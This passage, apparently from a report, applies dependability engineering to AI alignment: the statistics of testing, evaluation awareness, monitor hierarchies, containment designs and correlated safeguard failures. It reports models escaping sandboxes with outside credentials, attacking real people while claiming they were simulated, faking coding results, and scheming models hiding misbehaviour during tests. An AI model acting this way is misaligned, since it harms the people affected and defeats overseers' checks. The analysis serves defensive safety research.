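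OpenAI raises a different objection, which concerns scheming. Developers normally repeat the loop until the bad behaviour disappears. For an ordinary bug, this is good evidence of a repair, but the behaviour would also seem to disappear if a scheming model had learned to hide it better. Those who make the bug argument accept that it doesn't cover this case, and that this case may carry most of the risk. The argument seems right about a large share of the failures seen so far, but how much of the danger it covers is unknown and can't be determined from the number of bugs fixed.

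### Is alignment provably impossible?

At the other extreme, according to Dung and Mai, Arvan (2025) argues that perfect alignment and interpretability are provably impossible. One natural argument for such a conclusion is that any record of good behaviour is finite, and infinitely many rules are consistent with it, including rules that prescribe something terrible in a situation nobody has tried. Looking inside the model does not obviously help, because any interpretation of its internal features is also a hypothesis that researchers have checked against a finite number of cases. On this view, developers could keep finding and correcting misalignment forever without *knowing* that the model's disposition is right.

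This argument against certainty is hard to fault, but it applies equally to any conventional program that engineers have tested and not formally proved correct. Avižienis and colleagues already accept that testing every possible input is generally impractical, and dependability in their sense requires only that failures be acceptably rare and mild. A defender of the impossibility claim can answer that aircraft engineers have specifications and long operating experience, while AI developers have little of either and may not get to learn from a catastrophe. That is a serious point, but it is about how much evidence a developer needs before relying on a model, which a proof that certainty is unattainable doesn't settle.

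Training is also more likely to produce some of the rules that fit the evidence than others, even though all of them are logically possible. The triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found were sometimes surprising, but most of them resembled the training data in some way. If models generalise in patterned ways, researchers can learn the patterns and look for misalignment first where it is most likely. This doesn't guarantee that they will find it, since a pattern found in today's models may not hold in a later one.

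Dung and Mai note that a mathematical guarantee that a system is safe might rest on too narrow a definition of safety, or might apply only to systems that perform too poorly for anyone to use. The relevance of an impossibility proof likewise depends on its definitions. If "alignment" means a disposition that is correct in every conceivable situation, developers can accept that they will never establish it and still have good reason to retrain a model that deceives its users in 13 per cent of tests. Even if only half of the measured improvement in o3 was real, the training would have left far fewer covert actions for outside safeguards to catch.

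## What testing can show about the faults that remain

After each round of fault removal, the developer decides whether to do another round or release the model, based on how much misalignment it thinks is left. The people who design the containment need the same estimate. Suppose the coding agent will handle 100 million tasks in a year, and its operator can accept one faked result reaching a customer in that time. If the agent fakes a result in one task in a million, it will produce about 100 fakes, and the reviewer has to catch 99 of them. If the rate is instead one in ten thousand, the agent will produce about 10,000 fakes, and a reviewer who catches 99 per cent of them will let about 100 through.

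Fault forecasting is meant to supply this estimate. Avižienis and colleagues require a system's specification to state how frequent and how severe its failures are allowed to be, for given classes of fault and a given environment of use. The forecaster can then compare the estimate with these limits.

A weak model doesn't need a low failure rate if it is unable to do serious harm. This argument is getting harder to support. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But as such judgements become less secure, the case that a model is safe depends more on its failure rate.

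### The rule of three

Suppose that testers run n trials, that the trials are a fair sample of real use, and that each trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, independently of the others. The probability that all n go well is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

Now suppose the testers see no failure. They can reject any value of p so large that a clean run of this length would come up less than one time in twenty. The borderline value satisfies e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and therefore

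p < 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to five sizes of test. The first three are the sizes of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test of Mythos 5, Anthropic's automated audit and OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks. The calculation assumes, for illustration, that no run in these tests went wrong.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at that rate in 100 million tasks |
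|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7% | 7 million |
| 2,300 | 0.13% | 130,000 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | about 5,600 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

It takes three million trials without a failure to support a claim that a system's failure rate is at most one in a million tasks. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million tasks would still fail about 100 times. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't establish that.

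Probability applies to software failures even though a program does the same thing every time it gets the same input. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that the uncertainty comes from not knowing which inputs will arrive or where the faults are, so failures look random to the user. Language models add more randomness because they usually choose their words partly by chance.

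The rule is also optimistic in several ways. A single failure raises the ceiling from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 4.7 million trials instead of three million for the same ceiling. If the developer retrains the model to correct the failure, the count strictly starts again, because the earlier trials tested the old model. Anthropic published new models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026, which leaves little time to run enough trials on each one.

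Trials are often not independent either. Anthropic's audit runs about two sessions on each scenario, and these will tend to have the same result. In the worst case, if they always do, the audit amounts to 1,150 independent trials, and the ceiling doubles.

The testers must also recognise a failure when they see one. If the judge spots a failure only with probability c, a run of n trials with no failure reported supports only

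p < 3/(cn).

A judge that spots only half of all failures doubles the number of trials needed. If the judge never spots a subtle kind of failure, no number of trials is enough. The oracle problem therefore limits forecasting as well as fault removal.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Engineers met this limit long before anyone applied it to AI. In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, testers would have to run a flight computer for three billion hours without failure, which would take one machine more than 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method avoids this problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as engineers fix bugs,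 still need far too much testing. Combining several separately written programs does not help either, because confirming that they fail independently would take as much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. If testers start with no opinion, treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after n clean trials the probability that the next m will also be clean is

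(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is about one half. After three million trials without a failure, there is about an even chance that the next three million will also be free of failures, and about a 3 per cent chance that the next 100 million will be.

A tester who already has good reasons to expect a low failure rate can support a stronger claim than the tests alone allow. The 1993 paper examines such reasons, including the quality of the engineering process, the reliability of the components and the record of failures during development. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence raises the level of dependability that engineers can support, but not by enough. Engineers can end up confident of a rate a thousand times lower than the tests alone can show only if they were nearly that confident beforehand. Their later survey adds that people know little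 about how much the various assurance techniques improve reliability, and that the record of earlier systems provides little evidence about novel ones.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers in that they can run thousands of identical copies of a model at once and combine the copies' trials. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so a trial in which the model writes 25,000 tokens costs a dollar at list price, before input and grading. Three million trials would cost about $3 million, which a large laboratory can afford. A target of one in a billion would take three billion trials and cost $3 billion, and the developer would have to pay again for the next model.

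AI developers are worse placed to get the other kinds of evidence. They have no full specification to check a model against and can't read its design, and a record compiled on weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. This is partly why interpretability is attractive. If researchers could identify a disposition inside the model, they wouldn't need to run millions of trials to see it affect the model's behavior, though the audits of planted faults suggest that researchers are not close to being able to do this.

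This limit matters only when the target failure rate is very low. An ordinary test programme can show that a coding agent is good enough for a shop that can tolerate a few wrong shipping charges. When a failure could be catastrophic, no test programme can show that fault removal is finished. The same arithmetic makes containment look attractive, because catching all of 300 planted fakes is enough to show that a reviewer misses fewer than one in a hundred of that kind. Multiplying that miss rate by the model's own failure rate is valid only if the model and the reviewer fail independently.

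### When the tests do not resemble real use

The discussion so far assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but software that passes a demanding test can still fail an easier one. Littlewood and Strigini write that it is usually impossible to extrapolate from failure-free running in one context to another, even a similar one.

After Dubiński and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model on good conversation, it still gave bad answers to 0.41 per cent of questions asked under the Python instruction. Testers would have needed to ask about 730 such questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer. With standard questions, they might never have seen one, however many they asked.

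Even a correct failure rate applies only to a particular pattern of use. If the coding agent fakes results only on hard tasks with visible tests, and such tasks make up 1 per cent of one customer's work and 20 per cent of another's, the second customer will see twenty times the failure rate with the same model. A single published rate averages over customers, so it will be too low for customers with the most tasks of this kind.

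Testers can reduce the problem by sampling test cases from records of real use, in proportion to how often each kind of situation occurs. This is sensible for common failures but helps less with rare ones, because the records may not yet include the situations that matter most. It also relies on the model treating a replayed situation as it would the original.

### A model that recognises the test

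Ordinary software seldom behaves differently when it is being tested, though Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test cycle. Language models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, even though nobody designed them to.

The rule of three can give far too low an upper bound on the failure rate if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects one, and testers run 1,000 trials without a failure. The rule puts the failure rate below 0.3 per cent. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those trials, only the other 40 are evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound is 7.5 per cent. If it suspected a test every time, the trials give no upper bound for real use, and running more of the same kind would not help.

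Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example of how hard this makes test results to interpret. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports for the news site Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

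We can conclude from the first pair of figures that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of that particular sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. The drop is more than twelvefold, which is hard to attribute to chance. Most of the change came before Mythos 5.2, since Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 3.3 per cent. The result is also a reason to keep the containment, because 3 per cent is a high rate for a model that may face such situations many thousands of times.

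The rate in real use could be lower or higher than 3.1 per cent. Anthropic weakened the sandbox to see what the model would do with an opening, and such openings may be much rarer in practice, which would make the real rate lower. But if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the real rate could be higher. Nobody can calculate how far these two effects offset each other.

It is also easy to read too much into the 96 per cent figure. A model can consider whether it is in a test without believing that it is, and even a model that believes it may behave as it would anywhere else. An employee who wonders whether an odd email is the company's own phishing exercise might handle it the same way in either case. The figure also can't be applied to Anthropic's sandbox result, which comes from a different test.

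Anthropic's own audit addresses more directly whether awareness of a test affects what a model does. According to cheema, internal readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a forecaster would need that estimate to correct the measured rate. A developer could try to obtain it by artificially raising and lowering the awareness and observing what changes, as OpenAI did with o3 in its work on anti-scheming training.

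Without such an estimate, people can disagree about what caused an improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports such a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. They agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in their investigations of the AISI incident, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they were trained better or because they recognised the evaluation.

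Awareness of tests can also make behaviour worse. In that incident Mythos 5 attacked real people, often reasoning that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently justified this belief with invalid arguments. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but less pronounced results.

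Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A bad result then counts nearly in full, while a good one counts for less if the model may have suspected a test. Tests could still clear a model if the developer showed that this suspicion makes no difference to its good behaviour, but the number of clean trials isn't enough to show that.

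Real use is the most realistic test of a system. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that tracking what agents do in service has become more important because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. Developers can use records from service to forecast failures as well as to detect them. Anthropic's mostly automatic search for further cyber incidents showed that the volume of records is manageable. However, waiting for failures in service is acceptable only if containment keeps them small, so this kind of forecasting depends on fault tolerance.

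### Checking the estimate

A safety case sets out the whole argument so that others can look for flaws in it. For the coding agent, the main claim might be that no more than one faked result a year will reach a customer. Two claims would support it, one about how often the agent fakes results and another about how often the reviewer misses them, each with its evidence and assumptions. One assumption would be that the test tasks resemble the customers' tasks.

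Doubt about such an assumption can swamp the result of the tests. Suppose the argument is sound with probability 0.95, and the failure rate is then one in a million. With probability 0.05 the tests were unrepresentative, and the rate is one in a thousand. The expected rate is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000, which is fifty times worse than the safety case claims. Running ten times as many trials would shrink only the first term. To shrink the second, somebody has to examine the argument itself.

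Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". It was reasonable to give a few real incidents more weight than a large body of tests, because the incidents showed that some assumption behind the earlier rating was wrong. But "low" does not specify a failure rate, so nobody can use it to work out how many failures containment has to catch.

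Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 but calls Anthropic's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes", adding that they usually lead to good decisions. Mowshowitz also asks what higher score on the biology tests would have crossed the company's threshold. The same question applies to misalignment. Readers can't tell how much the tests contributed to the rating unless the developer says in advance what result would change it.

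Outside evaluators can examine the argument if they get to see enough of it. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, plus Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. The terms for Mythos 5.2 were similar, and METR (2026) refers readers to a later assessment, based on "much more internal information", for its broader view of research automation at Anthropic. Terms like these allow a useful check on capabilities, which was their purpose, but give evaluators little opportunity to find out how a developer built its alignment tests or which results it left out.

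In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. But in its own assessment of that speed-up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

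OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two interpretability organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators can't supply the missing millions of trials, but they can look for wrong assumptions, and sometimes their presence is enough to reveal one. For example, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found the ones that its first scan for cyber incidents had missed.

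## Containing a system that is presumed flawed

An operator who can't show that the coding agent's failure rate is low enough can still try to keep its failures from doing damage. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, describes dependability engineers' standard procedure for this. The system detects an error, then recovers by clearing the wrong state (error handling) and keeping the cause from acting again (fault handling).

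### Detecting an error

Detection is concurrent if it happens while the system is delivering its service, and preemptive if engineers suspend the service to look for hidden errors and dormant faults. A monitor that reads each action as the agent takes it performs concurrent detection. An error that nobody has detected is latent, like the shipping routine with three hard-coded charges on the day the shop installs it.

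*Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) lists seven kinds of check that can reveal an error. The table applies each one to the shipping routine.

| Check | How it works | For the shipping routine | Catches the fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Do the calculation again by separate means | Compare with the old routine's charge | Yes |
| Timing | Set a time limit | Require an answer within a second | No |
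| Reversal | Work back from output to input | Infer the parcel's weight from the charge | Usually |
| Coding | Carry redundant data, such as a checksum | Confirm that the order data arrived intact | No |
| Reasonableness | Set plausible limits | Reject negative or enormous charges | Only if the charge is far out |
| Structural | Check that data are properly formed | Confirm that each order has one charge | No |
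| Diagnostic | Feed in cases with known answers | Run test orders every night | Not if they are the same three orders |

The two most effective checks both need a second source of the right answer, either the old routine or the price list. The others take less effort and catch malformed or absurd output. They are still worth having because agents make many such mistakes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) reports "huge improvements" from lightweight checks on arguments, ranges and units, combined with safe defaults and rollbacks. But an agent that has learned to pass tests without doing the work produces output that looks fine, so catching it requires checking what the output means.

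To monitor a system presumed flawed, developers mostly use another model. Shah and colleagues propose a hierarchy in which a cheap monitor checks everything and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and expensive one.

### Recovering from it

Error handling takes three forms. Rollback returns the system to a checkpoint, which is a state it saved before the error. Programmers do this when they restore an earlier version of their code. Rollforward moves the system to a new state that is free of detected errors. The shop might charge every customer a flat rate until somebody repairs the routine, or an operator might pause the agent and give its task to a person. Compensation uses redundancy to correct the error immediately, as when a system stores three copies of a number and, if one is corrupted, uses the value that the other two share.

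Some systems always apply compensation, even when they haven't detected an error. Engineers call this fault masking, and Avižienis, Laprie and Randell warn that it can conceal a gradual loss of redundancy. Suppose three agents vote on every shipping charge, and one starts getting every charge wrong. The shop still charges the right amounts, so nobody notices that one more faulty agent would be enough to make the vote go wrong. Practical systems therefore usually detect errors as well as mask them.

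Avižienis and colleagues also describe using rollback first, then rollforward if the error persists. Retrying after rollback helps with diagnosis too, because an error that comes back shows that the fault is not intermittent. A language model's output is partly random, so a second attempt from the same checkpoint may well be honest. But an agent that fakes results whenever a task is hard and the tests are visible will do so on every retry, because the conditions are the same. Identical copies running side by side have the same weakness. Repeating a computation can deal with elusive faults, but tolerating a fault that occurs reliably requires a separately designed version.

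Fault handling then proceeds in four steps:

1. Diagnosis identifies and records the cause of the error, including its location and type.
2. Isolation excludes the faulty component from the service, which makes the fault dormant.
3. Reconfiguration brings in a spare or gives the component's tasks to others.
4. Reinitialisation checks and records the new arrangement.

The operator of the coding agent might find from the logs that the fakes all come from billing tasks. The operator could then revoke the agent's access to billing code, assign that work to a person, and update the access lists. These steps leave the fault in the model, and retraining the model to remove it would be maintenance.

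Isolation is harder for AI than for machinery because every copy of a model has the same disposition. A mechanic can replace a worn valve with another of the same make, but shutting down one copy of a model leaves the fault active in the rest. The operator has to withdraw the model from a whole class of tasks and replace it with something different, such as an older model, a conventional program or a person. However, the operator needs to know only which component is faulty, not why. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, was able to stop enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests without waiting for anyone to explain or correct the model's behaviour.

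### Three designs for tolerating design faults

Engineers can usually predict how a component will wear out and what errors will follow. Design faults and the errors they produce are unpredictable, so Hitt and Mulcare say these faults need more powerful techniques. Duplication alone won't help, since two identical computers with the same design fault will produce the same wrong answer. Hitt and Mulcare mention a widely used microprocessor whose arithmetic unit was found to have a design error.

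Powell and colleagues describe three main designs for this problem. All three use variants, which are components that different people have designed to the same specification, and an adjudicator, which determines what result to use.

A recovery block runs its variants one at a time. The system saves its state, runs the first variant and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and tries the next variant. If every variant fails, the block as a whole has failed and should do so safely. The shop could run the agent's routine first and keep the old routine as the alternate. A recovery block usually fails because several variants share a fault or because a variant shares a fault with the acceptance test. If the acceptance test consists of the same three orders that the agent could see, the fake will pass.

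N-version programming runs all the variants and takes a vote. It needs no independent standard for the right answer, which makes it attractive for AI. The system that controls trains at Termini station in Rome works this way. Three sections, each with its own power supply, vote on every decision, and a separate device shuts out any section that has failed. Separate teams wrote the application software in different languages.

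If each of three versions is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400. The vote produces a wrong answer even less often, because the wrong versions must also agree with each other. But the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and separately written programs can share mistakes.

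Voting also requires answers that the adjudicator can compare. Two correct programs may round a number differently, so the voter has to allow some tolerance, and Powell and colleagues name precision problems in the voter as a main cause of failure. The problem is much worse with language models, because two good programs or summaries will hardly ever match word for word. The shop could get around this by running three agents' routines on the same orders and voting on the charges they return, but a legal opinion has no such easy substitute to vote on.

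The last of the three designs, N-self-checking software, runs at least two components in parallel, each able to detect its own errors. A component can be a variant with an acceptance test or a pair of variants whose results are compared. The second variant in a pair needn't do the whole job. It can calculate less accurately, work backwards from the answer, or check some of the main variant's intermediate results. This could suit AI well, since checking work is often easier than producing it. The components fail mainly when their self-checks are poor.

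Powell and colleagues also describe data diversity, a method that needs fewer resources, in which the same program runs on slightly altered input. This can work because subtle faults often become active only on rare input values. The equivalent for a language model would be to reword the request. Conditional misalignment suggests that this would remove only some triggers. Rewording might remove an instruction to format the answer as Python code. But it would not help a user who asks what to do on a boring fishing trip, because any faithful rewording would still mention fishing, which is the trigger.

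### The flight controls of the Airbus A320

Suppose the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls back on the stick. In each flight control computer, the signal goes to two lanes, control and monitor. Each lane has its own processor, memory and power supply, and the two run differently designed programs that do the same job. Both lanes calculate how far the control surfaces on the tail should move, and each compares its result with the other's. Only the control lane drives the surfaces. If the results diverge, the computer's output is cut off.

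The computer goes straight from detection to isolation without determining which lane was right. This is fast and avoids the risk of a wrong diagnosis, but a healthy control lane loses its output whenever the monitor lane is at fault.

The aircraft still has to fly, so any of four computers can control its pitch. There are two computers of each of two types, and the types have different processors and manufacturers. Each type runs two programs, so there are four different pitch control programs. One computer at a time has control, and it regularly sends the others an "I'm alive" message. If it fails, the next one in a fixed order takes over without a noticeable jerk. The aircraft can also keep flying after losing computer control of some surfaces, because other surfaces can do the same job. If every computer fails, the pilots have a limited manual backup.

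All of this depends on a failed computer falling silent, because the next computer could not simply take over from one that kept sending wrong commands. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell call a system fail-controlled if it fails only in ways its designers have specified as acceptable, for example with "silence as opposed to babbling".

The shop could copy this design. Two agents from different developers would each write a shipping routine, and a short conventional program would run both on 10,000 past orders and compare the charges. If any charge differed, the shop would keep its old routine. A clerk with a price list would be the manual backup. The comparison would almost certainly expose hard-coded answers, unless both agents had hard-coded the same ones and also got the other charges wrong in the same way.

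Comparing two agents' answers would work for a shipping charge because the charge is a number, the price list determines it, and the shop can wait. Two competent agents asked for a marketing plan would routinely disagree, so their disagreement wouldn't show whether either had a fault.

### Two lines of defence at Google DeepMind

Shah and colleagues take their second line of defence from computer security. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, which suggests access control, anomaly detection and audited logs. They expect access control to work better for AI than for staff, because AI systems will probably do more specialised tasks and a developer can therefore limit each one's permissions more finely. For example, an agent that calculates shipping charges doesn't need to read the payroll. Developers can also use sandboxes and harden the environments where agents act.

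These measures closely match the engineering steps. Monitoring detects errors. Restricted permissions and sandboxes confine an error before anyone has detected it, much as the separate power supplies at Termini keep a failure in one section from spreading. Human approval acts as an acceptance test with a person as the adjudicator. Restoring a saved version is rollback, and shutdown is isolation. Shah and colleagues describe a safety case based on supervision, in which the developer likewise argues that it would notice harmful output and act in time to prevent the harm.

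It isn't always clear which line of defence a measure belongs to. Shah and colleagues suggest training models to check with the user before any important and irreversible action, and to pause or act conservatively after unexpectedly negative feedback. To the user this looks like human approval, but if the model decides when to ask, the safeguard is part of the model's disposition, and a misaligned model may not ask. The check becomes containment only if software outside the model blocks the action until a person agrees. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues more generally that defences inside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks but are inadequate as the only barrier, because authorisation then depends on how the model interprets its instructions. The paper proposes leaving the reasoning and planning to the model and using independent mechanisms to enforce the limits.

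Google DeepMind already bases a model's protections on its capabilities, at least for misuse by people. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company evaluates whether a model is capable of causing severe harm and, if so, adds security and restricts deployment. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues expect that the argument from inability "may stop applying soon". Safety would then depend more on supervision.

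### Actions that cannot be undone

Rollback restores the system but doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. The shop can restore last night's database in a few minutes, but it can't unsend an email to 40,000 customers or take back a price list leaked to a competitor. Designers of conventional rollback systems call this the output commit problem, and they usually handle it by holding back each output until it is certain that the system will never need to return to a state from before that output.

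Containing an agent involves sorting its actions by how easily someone can reverse them. Edits to a file in a sandbox can go ahead at once and be checked afterwards. Payments, messages, deletions without a backup and releases to customers have to wait for a check. The sorting takes some judgement, because a series of reversible steps can add up to something irreversible. Waiting for checks also slows the agent down most on tasks where its output leaves the sandbox, which tend to be the ones people pay for.

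Shutdown has a similar limit, because some systems can't stop safely. A train generally can, but an aircraft in flight can't, which is why the A320 needs so many computers. An agent that loses its access halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may leave the company with two incomplete sets. An operator who relies on shutdown therefore has to make sure stopping is safe at every point, for instance by keeping the old records in service until the new ones are complete.

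### The price of false alarms

It is hard to build a monitor that catches fakes without stopping honest work. Catching every fake is easy if the monitor can flag everything.

Suppose again that the agent handles 100 million tasks in a year and fakes one result in ten thousand, and that the monitor catches 99 per cent of the fakes. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest results, the year's alarms are

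9,900 fakes + 999,900 honest results.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 168,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about a hundred people. The reviewers would also spend nearly all their time approving honest work, which would prepare them poorly to spot the rare real problem.

The hierarchy that Shah and colleagues propose helps a great deal here. Suppose a second monitor, just as accurate but with unrelated mistakes, checks only what the first one flagged. It sends 9,801 fakes and about 10,000 honest results to human reviewers, so roughly half the remaining alarms are real, and two people can handle them. But the second monitor also clears 99 fakes that the first had caught, which raises the number reaching customers from 100 to 199. An operator that can accept only one such fake a year would need far better monitors or a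 less faulty agent, however many people it hired.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* warns that wrapping every part of an agent in defences is inefficient and can create a false sense of security. It recommends checks that fit the plausible threats at each point and adapt to the state of the system. Avižienis and colleagues describe a similar effect in conventional systems. If designers assume that a failed component might do anything, they cover more kinds of failure, but they need more redundancy and more complex mechanisms, which can make the whole system less dependable.

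The opposite mistake is to assume too little. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between safeguards that fail to handle the faults they were designed for and safeguards designed for the wrong faults. Fault injection can expose the first problem. For example, if an operator plants 300 faults and the monitor catches 250, the monitor needs improvement. The second problem is harder to find, because whoever plants the faults probably shares the assumptions of whoever built the monitor.

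### Assuring the model or guarding it

Bloomfield and Rushby used ideas like these in 2024 to contrast two views of AI assurance. On the "trustworthy" view, developers gather evidence that the AI itself behaves well. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability view, which requires a nearly complete understanding of any component that safety depends on. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, so they would minimise trust in the AI by surrounding it with layers of simpler systems, called guards, some of which conventional engineering can assure to a high standard.

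This use of "trust" fits the older taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, who define trust as accepted dependence. They say that the less a system does to tolerate a component's failures, the more it trusts that component. By this measure, a company that deploys the agent's code directly trusts the agent completely, even if its managers say they are suspicious of AI.

In a nuclear power station, a control system runs the reactor from moment to moment, a limitation system pushes it back if it drifts out of its normal range, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. Similar layers for an agent would let it work freely within a budget, require approval once it behaves oddly, and cut off its access if the odd behavior continues. This would also make false alarms less disruptive, since most would delay the agent instead of halting it.

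Bloomfield and Rushby don't count guardrails that developers train into a language model as independent guards, because the guardrails depend on the same opaque component they are supposed to check. In their 2025 position paper, they ask for external checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". This standard is demanding because a developer would have to measure the reliability of both systems, and testing has a limited ability to measure how often rare failures occur.

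They also concede that many guards can't do their job without perceiving the world, which generally takes AI. A simple program can calculate whether a self-driving car will stop in time, but only after another system has detected the cyclist ahead. They conclude that both views are needed and that a range of designs lies between them. They also look for ways to place less trust in the guard's own AI, such as using diverse systems. For AGI, they doubt that guarding is feasible at all.

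The concession matters even more for language models than for cars. A car has a physical state, and engineers know the equations for braking. To judge whether a routine is an honest attempt or a fake, a guard has to understand both the task and the code, which is most of what the agent itself does. A much simpler guard model may miss the fake, while an equally capable one may need guarding too. Shah and colleagues consider using an earlier, already aligned model to judge the new one, but note that this works only as well as the first line of defence worked on the earlier model.

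In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby apply the argument to AI developers' safety frameworks. The first of their four questions is "What is the system?" This is a good first question because a guard that is adequate for an agent in a sandbox may be useless once a customer connects the same agent to a bank account.

Later work on agents mostly takes a middle position. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, treats safeguards at different stages as complements. Checks on an agent's actions can't fully undo the damage from poisoned inputs, and an agent that perceives its surroundings accurately still needs limits on what it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby, but it also considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find weaknesses in whatever confines it. It replies that such failures don't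 show containment to be inherently ineffective, which is true but doesn't show that containment will hold. For a guarantee, the paper requires an explicit policy, a clearly defined set of components that must be trusted, and enforcement that covers every action.

These conditions are much easier to meet for some guards than for others. A spending limit, a blocked network connection or a list of files that an agent may open requires no understanding of what the agent is trying to do. Engineers can write such a guard in a few hundred lines of conventional code and test it thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby's case is strongest here, and it holds however opaque the model is. But the shop's agent must be able to change the shipping routine to do its job, and no list of permitted files can distinguish an honest change from a fake one. The shop therefore also needs a guard that can judge the work,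 and it has to decide how far to trust that guard.

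## Why separate safeguards fail together

Most containment plans use several safeguards, so that a faked result has to get past a sandbox, a monitor and a human reviewer before it reaches a customer. Dung and Mai give the arithmetic that makes this attractive. Suppose that ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and that harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. If they fail independently, the probability of harm is

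0.1^10 = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the probability is still one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add nothing.

Real safeguards fall somewhere in between, and it takes very little dependence to lose most of the benefit. Suppose that the ten safeguards fail independently in 99 cases out of 100, and that in the remaining case they all work or all fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same server. The probability that all ten fail is then

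0.99 × 0.1^10 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001,

which is ten million times the independent figure. Three such safeguards would fail together about twice in a thousand cases, so the other seven merely halve the risk. Adding more would not bring it below one in a thousand. To do that, an engineer would have to find and remove the shared cause.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence comes from ordinary software. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes how 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without consulting each other. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. After each version passed a test of 200 typical inputs, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more, chosen to resemble a lifetime of real use.

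| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program (average) | 700 |
| Three programs with a majority vote (average) | 40 |
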